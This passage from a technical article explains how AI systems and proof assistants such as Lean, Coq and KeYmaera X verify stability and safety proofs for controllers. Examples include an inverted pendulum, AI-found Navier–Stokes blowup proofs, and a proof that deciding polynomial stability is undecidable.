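Lean's kernel checked only 43 of the 296 obligations, and the other 253 rest on a solver's unsat result. For 52 of the 81 certificates, no obligation went to Lean. Solvers have wrongly returned unsat before. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes formulas for which Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, made this mistake, including one that any negative number satisfies. Nothing suggests that such a bug affected DynaCertBench, and the Lean-only run later proved every obligation for 64 of the certificates, so the remaining 17 depend on trust in a solver.

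The theorems that turn the inequalities into stability or safety also assume that every trajectory exists for all future time. This skips the first part of a controller proof. In the worked example the gap is easy to fill, because trajectories stay inside the unit disc and the escape lemma then applies. For another system in the benchmark, the assumption is false:

x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₁²x₂ and x₂' = −x₂

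The product p = x₁x₂ changes at the rate 2p(p − 1). From the state (2, 1), which is in the required domain, p starts at 2 and reaches infinity at time ½ log 2, or about 0.35. The target can still be stable, since trajectories that start close to it do not escape. But a theorem that assumes trajectories exist for all time does not apply to this system, even if every inequality is correct.

The benchmark leaves out most of the fourth part, the match between model and machine. Some systems do have an unknown constant, such as a frequency between 0.5 and 2, and a single certificate must work for every value in the range. None has random disturbances, which Cao and colleagues list as future work. The safety guarantee also ends when a trajectory leaves the problem's domain, so it doesn't rule out a trajectory that leaves and later enters the unsafe region from outside.

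### Special training and a special prover

Two other groups used language models on similar problems without Lean. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, fine-tuned a model to write polynomial barrier certificates. Few solved examples exist, so they worked backwards, choosing a polynomial B at random and then building a system that fits it:

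x' = −∇B + S∇B

Here S is a skew-symmetric matrix, so S∇B is at right angles to ∇B and doesn't change B. B therefore changes at the rate −‖∇B‖², which is never positive. For example, one such system with B = x₁² + x₂² is x₁' = −2x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂' = −2x₁ − 2x₂. Its solutions spiral into the origin while B falls at the rate 4(x₁² + x₂²).

This gives an unlimited supply of training problems with known answers, which could ease the shortage of control-theory training data. But the model may learn to undo this particular construction. Ren and Zhao report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than older numerical searches. They check each certificate by writing polynomials as sums of squares with numerical software, where rounding can hide a small violation. One of the older methods that Cao and colleagues tested uses a similar check, and only three of its seven certificates passed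 the exact check.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 with KeYmaera X, the prover for hybrid systems. KeYmaera X has built-in rules for differential equations, so its proofs can cover a system's motion as well as inequalities. Given a running summary of its earlier attempts, GPT-5 proved all five case studies, none of which the prover's own automation could solve. It proved only two when it received the full record of those attempts instead.

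In one case study, a forest department must keep prey x and predators y above minimum numbers and can add animals only at unpredictable times. The populations follow x' = ax − bxy and y' = dxy − gy. Both rates are zero at x = g/d and y = a/b. If neither population starts above these values, the department can add animals to reach them exactly, and the populations then stay constant until the next chance to add more, however long that takes. The proof script has 49 lines. Few KeYmaera X proofs exist online for a model to learn from, so this success is hard to attribute to familiarity with the language.

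### The missing comparison

LLM2Cert supports the weakest version of the transfer claim, that general models good at competition problems can also do part of a controller proof. Like other results from general models, this one can't show how much competition mathematics contributed.

Cao and colleagues did not test a competition-trained prover, though their obligations would suit one well because many are short inequalities between real numbers. The code and data are public, so anyone could test Goedel-Prover-V2 on the 43 obligations that reached Lean. A high score would be the first direct evidence that competition training itself carries over to the inequalities in a controller proof.

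## A complete controller proof: the inverted pendulum

LLM2Cert proves a certificate's inequalities one at a time. A finished controller proof combines them in a longer argument about a particular machine. The inverted pendulum, a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it, is a classic test case. The controller has to swing the pole up by pushing only the cart. Rouhling (2018), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function*, verified such a controller in Coq (now Rocq). This is one of the most complete machine-checked proofs of a nonlinear controller, but it assumes that solutions to the equations of motion exist and does not cover the program that would run on a real cart.

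### The swing-up controller

Let x be the cart's position, θ the pole's angle from upright and f the force on the cart. The cart has mass M, and the pole has length l with a mass m at its end. Newton's laws give

x'' = (f + m sin θ (l θ'² − g cos θ)) / D, where D = M + m sin² θ
l θ'' = g sin θ − x'' cos θ

The controller comes from a 2000 paper by Lozano, Fantoni and Block. It steers the total energy E, which is zero when everything is at rest with the pole upright and −2mgl when the pole hangs at rest. Without friction, only the force on the cart can change E, and it does so at the rate x'f. If the cart is at rest and E = 0, the pole has exactly the speed it needs to coast to the top. The target is therefore the set of states with x = 0, x' = 0 and E = 0, and the Lyapunov function measures how far the state is from it:

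V = ½(k₁E² + k₂x'² + k₃x²)

The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ are positive weights that the engineer chooses. Differentiating V along the motion gives

V' = x' · [ f(k₁E + k₂/D) + k₂ m sin θ (l θ'² − g cos θ)/D + k₃x ]

The controller can compute everything in the bracket, so it sets f to make the bracket equal to −k₄x', where k₄ is another positive constant. Then V' = −k₄x'², which is never positive.

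Solving for f means dividing by k₂ + k₁DE, so E must not be too negative. Let b be the smaller of k₂/(k₁(M + m)) and 2mgl. If |E| stays below b, the divisor is positive and the pole can't be hanging at rest. Since V is at least k₁E²/2, |E| stays below b if V starts below k₁b²/2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a pole that hangs still. If the pole hangs still with the cart at x = 0, the formula gives zero force, so someone has to push the pole first.

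V stops falling whenever the cart is at rest, so the proof needs LaSalle's principle to show that the trajectory approaches the states from which the cart could stay at rest forever. Rouhling shows that all of these states are in the target. If the cart stays at rest with E ≠ 0, the force must be constant, and cos θ must then satisfy one of two fixed quadratic equations at every moment. This leaves only a few possible values for cos θ, and it can't jump between them because it is continuous, so the pole doesn't move. The pole must then be either upright, which would make E zero, or hanging, which the bound on E rules out.

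The pole therefore approaches a motion that carries it to the top, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays there. Engineers usually switch to a second controller near the top to keep the pole upright.

### Mistakes in the published proof

Rouhling found several mistakes in the 2000 paper and repaired them all. One was a missing factor of k₁ in the limit on V. If k₁ = ¼, for example, requiring only V < b²/2 allows |E| to reach 2b. That range can include the state where the pole hangs at rest, from which the system never moves.

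Another part of the argument was circular. The formula V' = −k₄x'² holds only where the control law is defined. The paper assumed that the state stays in that region to show that V falls, then used the fall in V to show that the state stays there. The repair is to consider the first time at which V reaches k₁b²/2. The control law is defined until then, so V cannot have risen, and by continuity V at that time is no higher than its starting value. The starting value is below k₁b²/2, so V never reaches k₁b²/2.

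The paper also repeatedly assumed that if a quantity is zero at one moment, its rate of change is also zero then. A swinging pole is a counterexample, because its velocity is zero at the end of each swing while its acceleration is not. Rouhling replaced this part with the argument about the few possible values of cos θ, which is also simpler.

Some AI provers use an informal proof as guidance, and on this problem they would have to repair the proof as well as translate it.

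The development added about 2,500 lines to an existing Coq proof of LaSalle's principle. About 1,000 of them concern the pendulum, and the rest are general material on vectors, compact sets and derivatives. The pendulum part is about as long as Logical Intelligence's average Putnam proof, although line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable.

The proof assumes that solutions exist, because the only Coq proof of the standard existence theorem that Rouhling knew of used an incompatible version of the real numbers. Specifically, it assumes that each starting state has exactly one solution, represented as a function of all real times. If these functions only had to satisfy the differential equation from time zero onwards, they could take any values before then, and each starting state would have infinitely many solutions. The assumption would then be false and the theorem vacuous.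 Rouhling therefore fixed the values at negative times with the rule y(−t) = 2y(0) − y(t).

The corrected assumption is true for this system. The argument about V shows that the state stays in a bounded region where the control law is smooth, so the escape lemma would extend the solution to all future time.

### When the machine changes

The masses, the length and the weights are variables in the proof, so one proof covers a whole family of carts. Other changes to the machine cost more:

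| Change | Existence of solutions | Certificate theorem | Inequalities | Match with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier cart, controller updated | same argument | keep | recheck the starting condition | measure the mass |
| Heavier cart, controller not updated | redo | keep | redo, may fail | measure the mass |
| Friction at the hinge | redo | keep | redo with a new control law and target | measure the friction |
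| Force updated every 10 ms, with rounding | redo for each interval | replace | redo with error bounds | prove what the program computes |

If the engineer changes a mass and updates the control law to match, the same proof applies, but the set of permitted starting states changes. For a 1 kg cart starting at rest at x = 0, with a 0.1 kg mass on a 0.5 m pole and k₁ = k₂ = 1, the theorem covers a pole released from rest at up to about 149° from upright. With a 2 kg cart, the limit drops to about 88°.

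If the cart picks up a load and the controller keeps the old mass, the bracket in the formula for V' becomes −k₄x' + r for some error r. Then V' = −k₄x'² + r·x'. When the cart moves slowly, the second term can outweigh the first, so V can rise. The old proof then fails, and the controller may too.

*Friction at the hinge* is a more serious problem, because it requires a new control law and a new theorem. If it exerts a torque −cθ', the energy changes at the rate x'f − cθ'². Even with the cart at rest, V then changes at the rate −k₁cEθ'², which is positive while the pole has too little energy. The target motion also becomes impossible, because a cart at rest can't replace the energy lost at the hinge. Friction between the cart and the track is much easier to handle. If its strength is known, the controller can add a force that cancels it, and the old proof applies.

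A digital controller holds the force constant for 10 milliseconds while the state changes. This again adds an error r to the bracket, so V can rise slightly. LaSalle's principle requires that V never rise, so the proof needs a different general theorem, probably with the weaker conclusion that the state ends up near the target. Rounding also contributes to r, but usually far less. When a half-metre pole falls from near the top, its tilt grows by about 4.5% every 10 milliseconds, whereas one 32-bit operation normally has a relative error of at most about 6 parts in 100 million. Rounding could matter where k₂ + k₁DE is close to zero, since dividing by it then magnifies errors.

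A controller proof may need to be adapted to a different machine or to a model that includes friction, so it is more useful if it keeps the masses as variables and separates the general theorems from the facts about one machine. A competition proof doesn't need to be adaptable, because the problem is finished once someone has solved it. Training that only rewards proofs the kernel accepts doesn't favor proofs that are easy to adapt.

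### The specialised route: KeYmaera X

Some of this structure is built into KeYmaera X, the prover for hybrid systems. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues designed it so that users can write their own proof-search procedures. In its logic, [x' = f(x)] P means that P holds along every solution for as long as that solution exists. Stability becomes a single formula:

∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x ( ‖x‖ < δ → [x' = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε )

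*Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2021) derives Lyapunov's theorem as a proof rule for such formulas. The user supplies V, and the rule leaves only statements about real numbers to prove. Convergence proofs must also show that solutions last long enough, which the logic's rules for differential equations can establish.

One of their examples is a pendulum near the upright position with a motor at its hinge:

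θ'' = aθ − cθ' − u, with u = pθ + dθ'

Here a is g/l, c is the friction, and p and d are the controller's settings. They proved asymptotic stability for all a > 0, c ≥ 0, p > a and d > −c, using

V = ½(p − a)θ² + ¼[((c + d)θ + θ')² + θ'²]

Differentiating V gives V' = −½(c + d)[(p − a)θ² + θ'²], which is negative except at the target. One proof therefore covers every pendulum length and every amount of friction.

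This problem is much easier than the swing-up because the motor turns the pole directly and the model replaces sin θ with θ, which is accurate only near the top. Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues (2024), in *How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties*, made the same replacement in their own proof because the prover's arithmetic tools handle sines poorly. In their proof, the user still has to supply at least five intermediate claims, such as the existence of a level of V that trajectories must cross before they can leave a given ball. Automation then completes many of the branches. After changing the controller or V, an engineer can rerun the proof to see whether it still works.

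Larger systems take more effort. Tan and Platzer report that a system with six state variables required substantial manual arithmetic. They also found that a stability rule suggested in the literature is false for unbounded sets.

KeYmaera X derives its stability rules from a small set of axioms, but it relies on outside programs for arithmetic, and a wrong answer from one of them could lead to a false theorem. Rouhling's proof doesn't rely on such programs, but it assumes that solutions exist.

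### How much AI shortens the work

Nobody appears to have measured how much time AI saves on a proof that covers all four parts. The closest comparison is for a nuclear power plant's cooling system, one of the systems that Kabra and colleagues gave to GPT-5 and KeYmaera X. The controller must absorb a required amount of heat by a deadline without using too much coolant. They report that a human expert took three days to prove this by hand, though they call this anecdotal. Four parallel runs with GPT-5 produced a proof in 47 minutes for about $7, and a second set of four did so in 40 minutes for about $6.

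The model includes some of the timing of a digital controller. The controller runs, sets the flow and then waits for up to a fixed maximum time, and the proof covers every permitted delay. But the model uses exact arithmetic, and no theorem connects it to a program.

GPT-5 also received the model and a complicated formula for the safe starting states, so the three-day comparison covers only the proof, not the work of stating the theorem. In a harder version, the system had to find the starting conditions and a control strategy itself. It used up its $10 budget on the cooling system but solved the other four case studies.

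Language models can do some of that work. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) tested them on expressing 20 textbook motion problems in the same logic, and they succeeded on 70%, counting the best of five attempts at each. An engineer without an answer key would still have to work out which of the five was right.

The program raises a different problem, because its proofs must stay consistent with one another and with code that may change. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 software projects in Lean with 2,705 specifications, which are statements of what the code must do. In the main test, an agent had 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs for a project. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. *Vero* does not list control software among its subjects,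 and newer models would probably score higher. But the gap between the two figures matters here, because a controller with 87% of its specifications proved has no overall guarantee.

Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left to prove, typically a group that depended on the same few missing invariants (facts that stay true while the program runs). In 80 of the 82 complete solutions across all agents and both versions of the test, at least one helper lemma helped prove two or more specifications. Other runs proved 84% of the specifications that needed no helper lemma, compared with 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

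A controller proof is likely to have chains of lemmas in which one fact supports several results. For example, the fact that V stays below its limit supports the control law's validity, the formula for V' and the existence of solutions. Competition problems can also need long chains of lemmas, but each chain has to support only one theorem.

Agents sometimes proved more when they could choose the code. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and then proved all 250 specifications, up from 201 with the original algorithms. A slower program could be unacceptable for a controller with a 10-millisecond deadline, so the specification would have to include the deadline.

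There is also some evidence that training on the target subject helps with software proofs, as it did with optimization. Nanjing University's *Recent Research Progress* (2026) reports that a proof system with a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model raised the success rate on theorems related to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, from 40.3% to 77.6%. According to the same page, verifying two distributed systems, IronRSL and IronKV, took 3.7 person-years, so even partial automation could save a great deal of work.

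### Neural controllers in TorchLean

When the controller is a neural network, its formula can have thousands of terms, and a prover can't handle them one by one as in the pendulum proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks in Lean and computes bounds on their outputs over whole regions of states. For example, if a network computes max(0, x − y), with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. The same method can bound V' over a box of states. If the upper bound is negative, V falls at every state in the box.

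Simple bounds of this kind are often too loose. For x between 0 and 1, they place x − x between −1 and 1, because they treat the two terms as unrelated. Tighter methods track linear relations between quantities. On 30 test properties of an image classifier, simple intervals verified none and the linear method in Lean verified six. An outside optimizer found bounds strong enough for 13, but Lean must check those bounds before they count as verified.

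George and colleagues also tried a neural controller with a neural Lyapunov function, V. One stage, which searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and adjusts the networks, took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with 32-bit arithmetic defined bit by bit in Lean. Training the networks elsewhere and using Lean to check the result is more practical. For a small box of states, TorchLean also computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss used in the search, but that bound alone doesn't show that V falls throughout a useful region.

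TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes a tactic that reads the Lean code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error, which may be the most useful part of the paper for a deployed controller. Such bounds could supply the rounding part of the error r in a digital controller, but the part due to the 10-millisecond delay would need a separate proof about the pendulum's motion. The bounds apply to the arithmetic as Lean defines it, and the proof does not cover the processor or any GPU code.

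## Research proofs about differential equations in 2026

The pendulum proof had to assume that solutions exist. In the second half of 2026, AI systems filled much larger gaps while proving much harder theorems in Lean. One theorem shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, and another that no algorithm can decide stability for every polynomial system. These proofs are the strongest evidence so far that AI can handle analysis in Lean, although the only one whose cost is known took millions of dollars.

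### Blowup with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid by its velocity u and pressure p at every point and time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f and ∇·u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid with viscosity ν and an outside force f. The second means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made it a Millennium Prize problem to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Viscosity evens out the motion, but nobody knew whether it always does so fast enough to keep the flow smooth.

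Progress on competition mathematics in Lean does not carry over to control-theory proofs. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, published in September, proves that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed at time 1, while the kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts in a bounded region for a limited time. No smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time under this force, which counts as a counterexample under the official problem statement. The first part of a controller proof also concerns whether solutions last for all future time, but for a system with a handful of state variables instead of a whole fluid.

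Any flow satisfies the first equation if we set f equal to the left side. The hard part is keeping f smooth while u blows up. Adding a force to the earlier loop gives x' = −x³ + f. The trajectory x(t) = 1/√(1 − t) goes to infinity at time 1, but so does the force it needs, x' + x³ = (3/2)(1 − t)^(−3/2). In a fluid, the large terms can cancel.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the core has a radius of about τ^(1/2), a height of about τ^(1/2−h) and speeds of about τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a small positive number. The core's volume is about τ^(3/2−h), and its energy, volume times speed squared, is about τ^(1/2−3h). The energy therefore tends to zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

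This vortex alone would still need an infinite force in a ring around the core, so the proof adds rapid oscillations there. An oscillation can average to zero while its square does not, as with sin x and sin² x, so the oscillations can carry momentum through the fluid without adding net velocity. This supplies the missing force from inside the fluid, and further corrections leave a smooth remainder.

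### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet. Together they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

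OpenAI's staff steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and proved blowup there without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used the coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

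The agents built on an approach known as forcing, which Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with developing. Tao (2026) explains that their method builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying waves, which the slower motion amplifies exponentially. The oscillations in OpenAI's proof also grow by drawing energy from the flow around them, but they are used to cancel the unwanted force, and the blowup happens in the vortex. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University objects that OpenAI began after hearing rumours of similar unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its release.

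### What the Lean version covers

The proof constructs its flow directly, so it avoids one of Mathlib's gaps by not needing a general theorem that solutions exist. It still needs a uniqueness argument, to rule out a better-behaved solution under the same force, and a lot of Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves. OpenAI's announcement gives no line count for this supporting theory, but one file about an operation on periodic functions has more than 1,000 lines. Some fluid theory already existed outside Mathlib. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a library from July 2026, contains sorry-free proofs that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a weaker sense, which allows flows that are not smooth.

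Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared that file with the written proof. The operation is to solve

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for a periodic function φ. For a wave with whole-number frequencies k₁ and k₂, this means dividing by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. That number is zero only if both frequencies are zero, but it can be very small when they are large, so the division can magnify high-frequency waves. F must be smooth enough to make up for this. The written lemma bounds φ using four more derivatives of F than of φ, while the Lean theorem needs five, because it adds up the waves differently. The Lean theorem is weaker than the lemma it was meant to check, though still strong enough for the final result.

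Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

This doesn't cast doubt on OpenAI's theorem, but it does mean that a Lean proof of the final theorem doesn't verify each step of the accompanying paper. An engineer who takes an intermediate bound from a written controller proof, such as the largest disturbance the machine can tolerate, needs a Lean theorem for that bound too.

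### Blowup without a force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force. This result is stronger because the fluid breaks down through its own motion alone. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy as one experts had expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats a pattern at smaller and smaller scales. An error estimate then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

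The same two steps work for √2. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396, which is 0.000604 less than 2. The slope of x² is at least 2.8 from 1.414 upwards, so an exact root must lie within 0.00022 of 1.414. For a fluid, the unknown is an entire flow instead of a number, and the estimate is far harder. Engineers use a similar approach when they find a Lyapunov function with rounded coefficients using numerical software, then check the inequalities exactly.

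Tao reports that AI was used heavily and that there is a Lean version, but does not give the number of agents, the running time or the cost. The paper is 79 pages long, and its proof depends on a numerical certificate that was not yet public in November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

In August, the pair had already proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two related systems, starting from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. They had the Euler result on 15 August and a Lean check a week later. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026), they used Claude and Codex, Buckmaster paid for the computing, and the whole collaboration lasted about a year. Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician and a language model can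 now do all this work in a month, as quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. Research-level analysis in Lean therefore doesn't always take thousands of agents, though here it took two expert mathematicians.

### No algorithm for every stability problem

Another result from 2026 is directly about stability, unlike the Navier–Stokes theorems, which concern fluids. A polynomial system is homogeneous if all its terms have the same degree, as in x' = −x³. The system's target, zero, is globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory converges to it.

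Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for all homogeneous polynomial systems of degree three with rational coefficients, once the number of variables is large enough. The same holds for every higher odd degree. Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976 whether an algorithm could decide stability for polynomial systems, and later conjectured that none could.

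The proof turns any computer program into a system that is stable exactly when the program eventually stops. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, a classic result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so none can decide stability either. The construction has five steps:

1. Write down a set of quadratic equations that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. This uses the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. The program changes only the constants in the equations, so the number of variables stays fixed.
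2. Turn every candidate solution into a wave whose frequencies measure how far the candidate is from solving the equations. A wave with a nonzero frequency averages to zero, so the sum of all the waves has a nonzero average exactly when a true solution exists.
3. Build a polynomial differential equation that generates this sum as time passes, so that its long-run average over time reveals the answer.
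4. Build a homogeneous system that keeps a running total of the sum. If the average is nonzero, the total drifts away and every trajectory shrinks in the long run. If the average is zero, some trajectory grows.
5. Reduce the degree to three by adding variables.

For the single equation n² = c, the second step could use the sum of 2^(−|n|) cos((n² − c)φ) over all integers n. When c = 4, the terms for n = 2 and n = −2 are constant at 1/4 each, and every other term averages to zero as φ goes from 0 to 2π, so the sum averages 1/2. When c = 5, no term is constant, so the average is zero.

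The fourth step relies on a property of homogeneous systems. If r is a state's distance from zero, then after a change of time scale, log r changes at a rate that depends only on the state's direction from zero. For x' = −x³ there are two directions, left and right, and the rate is −1 in both. In larger systems the rate can be positive in some directions, and the target is stable exactly when the rate's highest possible long-run average is negative.

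In the last step, products of the old variables become new variables. If x₁ and x₂ follow equations of degree five, the product x₁² changes at the rate 2x₁x₁'. This rate has degree six in the old variables, so it can be written with degree three in x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². An extra term controls the states that do not correspond to any x₁ and x₂.

### What undecidability means for one controller

The theorem rules out a single procedure for all such systems, but not a proof for a particular controller. Every stable homogeneous system has an algebraic certificate built from a polynomial, and for each degree an algorithm can decide whether such a certificate exists. Trying one degree after another will therefore eventually prove that a stable system is stable, but the search never ends for an unstable one. No general formula can give the degree at which to stop, because the search would then decide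 stability for every system, which the theorem rules out. So a failed search, whether by a language model or another method, is not in general evidence of instability.

The proof applies only above a certain number of variables. Shevchenko and colleagues do not compute this number, but it is very large. The problem may also be undecidable with far fewer variables. Algorithms exist for one and two variables, and the three-variable case is open. Most controllers have few variables, and an engineer can choose a control law to suit a known certificate, as in the pendulum proof. However, Shevchenko and colleagues also show that the problem is undecidable for general polynomial systems of degree three or more. For those systems, nobody knows whether a search through certificates would find every stable case.

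The general model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated the original results and wrote the Lean proofs on 26 July. Shevchenko and colleagues then rewrote the paper, with help from other models, and spent considerable time checking that the main Lean statements matched it. After another researcher, Korda, used AI to prove a similar result for ordinary stability, the group extended its work to cover that case.

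Their two Lean libraries are sorry-free and use only Lean's standard axioms. They include much supporting theory, such as part of the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem and a proof that stable homogeneous systems have certificates. They avoid the question of how long a solution lasts by considering only trajectories that exist for all future time, and by making existence part of the definition of stability. For one variable, such a definition could look like this:

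```lean
def StableAtZero (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ δ > (0 : ℝ), ∀ a : ℝ, |a| < δ →
    ∃ x : ℝ → ℝ, x 0 = a ∧ ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t →
      HasDerivAt x (f (x t)) t ∧ |x t| < ε
```

Unlike the earlier definition of `Stable`, this one requires a lasting trajectory from every starting state near zero, so a system whose solutions escape to infinity does not satisfy it. Proving that a controller is stable in this sense still requires constructing the trajectories.

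### The price of missing theory

OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Company representatives said at a press conference that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports. The programmer Simon Willison reached the same figure by pricing 300 billion output tokens, the total for every problem OpenAI tried, at GPT-6 Astra's public rate. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. The true cost could be quite different, since the model that produced the proof is not for sale.

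| Task | Price |
|---|---|
| Cooling-system proof, GPT-5 with KeYmaera X | about $7 |
| PutnamBench problem, Aleph Prover | about $74 on average |
| AutoformBench task, including missing theory | at most $200 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | about $6.5 million at public rates |

A typical controller proof should cost far less than the last of these. OpenAI's agents spent 88 of the 105 hours finding a new proof, and GPT-6 Astra, a model available to customers, spent the other 17 writing it in Lean. For most controllers the mathematics is already in textbooks, so the remaining work is closer to the Lean stage. OpenAI has not published a separate price for that stage, and Shevchenko and colleagues give no cost for their work, so the cost of a typical controller proof is not yet known.

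The cost per controller also depends on how much of the theory others can reuse. The largest Lean proof so far, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has 17 million lines and Mathlib as its only direct dependency, according to a statement by Lean organisations in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Agents can evidently build a great deal of theory, but they build what their own theorem needs. For example, OpenAI's estimates for one fixed operation on periodic functions are unlikely to help with proofs about a robot arm.

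Morrison's challenge problem on lean-eval, *Linear ODE with negative-real-part eigenvalues is asymptotically stable*, is a basic theorem of control engineering. The task is to prove that every solution of x' = Ax tends to zero if all eigenvalues of the matrix A have negative real part. The suggested proof bounds the solution's size by a polynomial in t times a decaying exponential. Engineers use this theorem routinely, so a version in Mathlib would be more useful for controller proofs than either Navier–Stokes repository.

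Volunteers also check proofs of famous theorems. Within a day of the Riemann announcement, they had run several independent proof checkers and confirmed that the Lean statement expressed the intended theorem. The owner of an ordinary controller would have to pay an engineer to check the Lean statement about it.

### Competition skill or general ability

No competition-trained prover is credited with any of these results. OpenAI used an unreleased model and GPT-6 Astra, Shevchenko and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and Alpöge and Buckmaster used Claude and Codex for their Euler work. General models are also very good at competition problems, and training on them may have helped with these proofs, but OpenAI's announcement does not describe its model's training data. Nobody has compared two models that differ only in how much competition mathematics they were trained on.

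The way the agents worked probably mattered a great deal. They divided the problem, exchanged partial results and built on a solved special case. A prover that writes one proof at a time does none of this. The AutoformBench results also suggest that the way of working matters, since most of the success there depended on running Lean and revising. But the underlying model mattered too. OpenAI launched the effort because its new model had improved sharply, and it switched to a further trained version during the run, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the model and how much to the 10,000 agents.
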